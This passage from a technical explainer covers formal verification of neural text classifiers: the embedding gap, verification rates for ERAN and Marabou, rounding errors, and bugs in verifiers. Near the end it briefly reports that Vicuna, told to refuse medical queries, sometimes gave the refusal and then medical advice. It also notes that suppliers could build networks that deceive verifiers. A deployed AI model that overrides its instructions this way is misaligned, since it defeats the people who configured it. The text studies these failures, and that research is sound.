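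If a token may change, the verifier also has to follow each alternative. Two possible tokens at each of 100 steps give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different answers. Enclosing the possible tokens in a region would avoid listing every answer, but the error from each step would carry into the next, as in recurrent networks. Many systems also choose tokens partly at random, so a proof would have to bound probabilities instead of margins.

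Some questions about text generation are undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with ordinary softmax can carry out any computation if they can write intermediate steps and read them back. For arbitrary input texts, the construction needs information about the relative positions of tokens. No algorithm can therefore decide for every such transformer whether it ever finishes its answer, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem for ordinary programs.

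A faster verifier would still need a property to prove, and no agreed formula defines a correct free-text answer. Word-for-word equality is too strict, because "at 3 pm" and "at three in the afternoon" are equally good answers. A list of forbidden phrases is precise but misses paraphrases. A second network could score the answers, but the proof would then be about that network's scores, which can be wrong.

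Exact formulas exist for narrower properties. The numerical answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and a program can check whether every opening bracket has a closing one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that accepts exactly the well-formed strings of brackets. A developer can also require that a model never reveals a particular password, but this rule covers only the password as written, so the model could still reveal it by spelling it backwards.

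## What does a certificate say about real sentences and running systems?

A verifier can also succeed and prove something of little practical use. The verified region may contain almost no sentences that anyone would write, or it may contain sentences that should have a different label. Both problems come from the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it should represent. The network the verifier analysed may also behave differently from the program people use.

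Nobody can convert sentence vectors back into text, so researchers can only embed sentences they already have and check which ones fall inside a region.

### Two boxes with nine messages

In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried to verify a classifier that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Some laws require chatbots to answer this question truthfully. Sentence-BERT turned each message into a vector of 384 numbers, and ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, checked regions around these vectors.

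The largest change ERAN could prove safe was 0.001 per number, but even the closest messages in the collection were about 0.05 apart. The proofs therefore probably covered only the original message.

The team also drew boxes around whole groups of messages. ERAN could not verify any of these boxes, although a simple linear classifier separated the classes with over 97% accuracy on the training messages. After the team reduced each vector to 30 numbers, ERAN verified two boxes, which held six and three messages. The smaller box held "who am i chatting with?", the same question with "with" misspelled, and the question without its question mark.

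### Small cubes and paraphrase boxes

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off on two datasets. The first has 3,400 messages to which a chatbot should reply that it is not human, including 680 ambiguous ones, and 3,400 other messages. The second has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. The classifiers were as small as those in the safeNLP benchmark and were about 94% accurate on test data.

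The team compared two kinds of region around the messages the classifier should recognise. A cube lets every coordinate change by the same amount. A paraphrase box encloses the embeddings of a message and several altered versions of it. The team altered the chatbot messages by repeating, deleting or reordering words, changing verb forms or adding "not". They used a language model called Polyjuice to write new versions of the medical queries.

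The table gives the share of regions that each verifier proved and the share of newly generated paraphrases that fell inside at least one region.

| Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New paraphrases inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cubes of ±0.005 | 88.67% | Not reported | 1.95% |
| Chatbot, cubes of ±0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot, paraphrase boxes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
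| Medical, cubes of ±0.005 | 97.86% | Not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes of ±0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, paraphrase boxes | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

ERAN verified nearly all of the small medical cubes, but these contained only 10 of 11,209 new paraphrases. Someone who chose cubes by verification success rate alone would pick these and get almost no protection against rewording.

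The paraphrase boxes did better than the larger cubes on both measures. On the chatbot data, the boxes and cubes had almost the same average volume, so the difference came mainly from their shape. The paraphrase boxes for that data together filled about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the smallest box around the training data, yet they contained almost half of the new paraphrases.

The last column counts paraphrases in all regions, including regions that neither verifier could prove. Marabou proved only about one in nine of the chatbot boxes, so probably far fewer than 47.67% of the paraphrases had a guarantee. The new paraphrases also came from the same kinds of automatic changes as the boxes, and real users may word their questions differently.

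Training the networks on the worst points that an attack could find inside the boxes raised the share of boxes that Marabou verified from 11.69% to 45.12% for the chatbot and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical data. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Simply adding Polyjuice's paraphrases to the training data lowered the medical share to 38.22%. This suggests that a network can learn the paraphrases and still change its label at points between them.

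On the medical network with the 82.24% share, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the boxes robust and ERAN proved 57.36%. At least 31% of the boxes were therefore robust, but ERAN could not prove it. CORA, another verifier based on abstract interpretation, proved 29.10% with boxes, but 55.73% when the team enclosed the same sentences in zonotopes instead.

### Sentences with another meaning

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined typos and word changes with rewordings by Vicuna, a larger language model, and counted only paraphrases inside verified boxes. In the best case, Marabou proved 21.89% of the chatbot boxes, which contained 21.65% of the paraphrases. For the medical data, the figures were 73.47% and 70.60%. The paraphrase totals, 44,013 and 15,530, equal the numbers of paraphrases the team generated to draw the boxes. If these were the same sentences, the two shares would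 be close because each verified box contains the paraphrases used to draw it, and the figures would show little about new wordings.

The same experiment measured embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. The team embedded altered versions of messages from the other class, 40,270 for the chatbot data and 12,709 for the medical data. None of the medical messages fell inside a verified region. In the worst case for the chatbot data, three regions contained a total of 101 altered messages. One was "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?", which fell inside a region for questions about whether the chatbot is human.

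Casadio and colleagues divide the three boxes by all 3,400 to get an embedding error of 0.09%. Marabou had verified only about 744 of the boxes, so the error rate among verified boxes was about 0.4%. The true rate may be higher, since the test covers only sentences that the team tried.

The measure also misses paraphrases that changed the meaning, because it treats every altered message as still belonging to its original class. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases from the chatbot data. One found the label wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. Filtering out paraphrases whose embeddings pointed in a very different direction from the original's raised the verified share from 15.92% to 21.89%, but the number of boxes with an embedding error rose from one to three.

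How much such an error matters depends on what the classifier does. Casadio and colleagues propose using a verified classifier to filter messages before they reach a language model. If a harmless question falls inside a region for medical queries, the chatbot refuses to answer it, which is inconvenient. The error is more serious when a dangerous message falls inside a region for safe messages, because the proof then guarantees that the filter will let it through.

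### Is distance the right measure?

Better boxes reduce the embedding gap but still rely on the assumption that nearby inputs should have the same label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that language researchers took this idea of robustness from work on images and that it covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. They propose "semantic robustness", which is closer to how people judge whether a text keeps its meaning, and test it with sentences generated from templates. Semantic robustness is harder to implement, but they find it can improve performance on complex phenomena where conventionally robust models fail.

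Negation, for example, should change the label in some cases but not in others. A chatbot should disclose what it is whether someone asks "if you are a chatbot" or "if you are not a chatbot". In a film review, adding "not" often reverses the opinion, so the label should change. Casadio and colleagues left negation out of their medical tests because a query about knee pain may no longer need medical advice if "pain" becomes "no pain". A radius cannot express these differences, and the robustness formula can only require a label to stay the same.

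In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certificates based on ℓₚ distances, which include straight-line distance and the largest change in any coordinate. They regard robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. They also cite growing evidence that it has other benefits, and note that certification has progressed from toy problems to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

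The argument about a minimal requirement is stronger for images than for text. Any small change to an image's pixels produces another image that an attacker can submit. Someone attacking a text classifier can submit only text, so a label change at a point that matches no sentence is not a security failure. A radius can therefore be too strict because it includes such points, and it can still exclude a paraphrase that lies farther away.

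A better argument for using regions in text verification is that a proof for a region covers every sentence inside it, including ones nobody thought to list. By this argument, the region should contain many relevant sentences and few with a different meaning, which researchers can test, but it does not need to define robustness.

Verifiers can also prove properties other than an unchanged label. Casadio and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Welbl and others used interval bounds to check that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted from its input.

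### Rounding errors

Even with a well-chosen region, a "verified" result can be false for the program that people run. Many verifiers treat the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. At the common 32-bit precision, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the next larger number that the computer can store is 100,000,008. Suppose a network computes the margin

**(100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 − 0.5.**

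For x = 1, the exact margin is 0.5, but the computer gets −0.5, so the label changes. Subtracting the two large numbers first would give the correct result, so the order of operations matters too.

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually much smaller than this, and they matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. But a complete verifier can certify regions that reach almost to the decision boundary, where a tiny error is enough to change the classification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims about an existing network. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results, which matters most when the supplier of a network has a reason to deceive whoever verifies it.

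Jia and Rinard conclude that a practically reliable verifier must account for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's. Some tools do part of this. PyRAT's developers say in the 2026 competition report that its results are sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they do not make this claim for GPUs.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Until 2026, the verification competition accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "disproved" it with such an input, and both answers could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers now require the input to lie exactly inside the region, and that they run the network themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but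 the result does not count against a tool that answered "verified". The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict can still depend on the software for inputs extremely close to the boundary.

### Mistakes in verifiers

Programming mistakes can have much larger effects than rounding. The SoundnessBench tests described in the first section used small networks with hidden counterexamples and exposed such mistakes in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou.

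α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library that mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of numbers with its mean. Zhou and colleagues found that the library always treated the distance from one patch to the next as equal to the width of a patch. In networks where the two differed, it computed wrong bounds without warning.

Marabou wrongly verified 19 of 20 problems on two small vision transformers. In the 2023 competition, it had also reported "verified" for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, results that later proved unsound. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

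Comparing tools, as the competition does, works poorly when two tools share a library, because both can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Hidden counterexamples avoid this problem, but they reveal only mistakes that affect the networks in the benchmark. SoundnessBench is now part of the competition's main track.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, has a simpler safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that its values lie within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but the check can miss errors that no sample exposes.

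Some tools report "verified" without a proof in the usual sense. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from the inputs it has tried, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Proofs that another program can check

A "verified" result is harder to check than a counterexample because it usually comes without evidence. Zhou and colleagues mention verifiers, described by Isac and others in 2022, that produce a proof a separate program can check, but the approach works with only one particular verifier.

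For the example network from the earlier sections, such a proof could consist of the split at x = 0 and the linear bounds that give a margin of at least 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x, that the bounds are valid for a ReLU, and that the sums are right. It does not need to check how the verifier found the split or the slopes. A mistake in that search can make the verifier miss a proof, but the checker would reject a false one. If the checker uses exact fractions, it would also reject a proof that is false because of rounding in the verifier.

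Some sources of error remain. The checker has to be correct, and the network may still round its numbers when it runs. The proof can also be very long if the search needed many branches.

### From the analysed network to the running system

A certificate holds for one set of weights and one property. Retraining the classifier or storing its weights with fewer digits produces a different network, which needs a new proof or a bound on how much it differs from the original.

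Two tools can interpret the same property differently. The competition's first file format for properties had no precise grammar, so each team had to write its own program to read it, and these programs differed slightly. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version with a formal grammar appeared in 2026, with shared software for reading it.

The proofs for sentence classifiers don't cover the model that turns sentences into vectors, so replacing Sentence-BERT with a newer model can move a sentence out of its verified region even if nobody changes the classifier.

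The system also has to act correctly on the classifier's label. Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna, without a separate classifier, to answer every medical query with a fixed refusal. In several cases it gave the refusal and then medical advice. They therefore suggest that when a verified filter recognises a critical question, a tightly controlled rule-based system should answer it instead of the language model.
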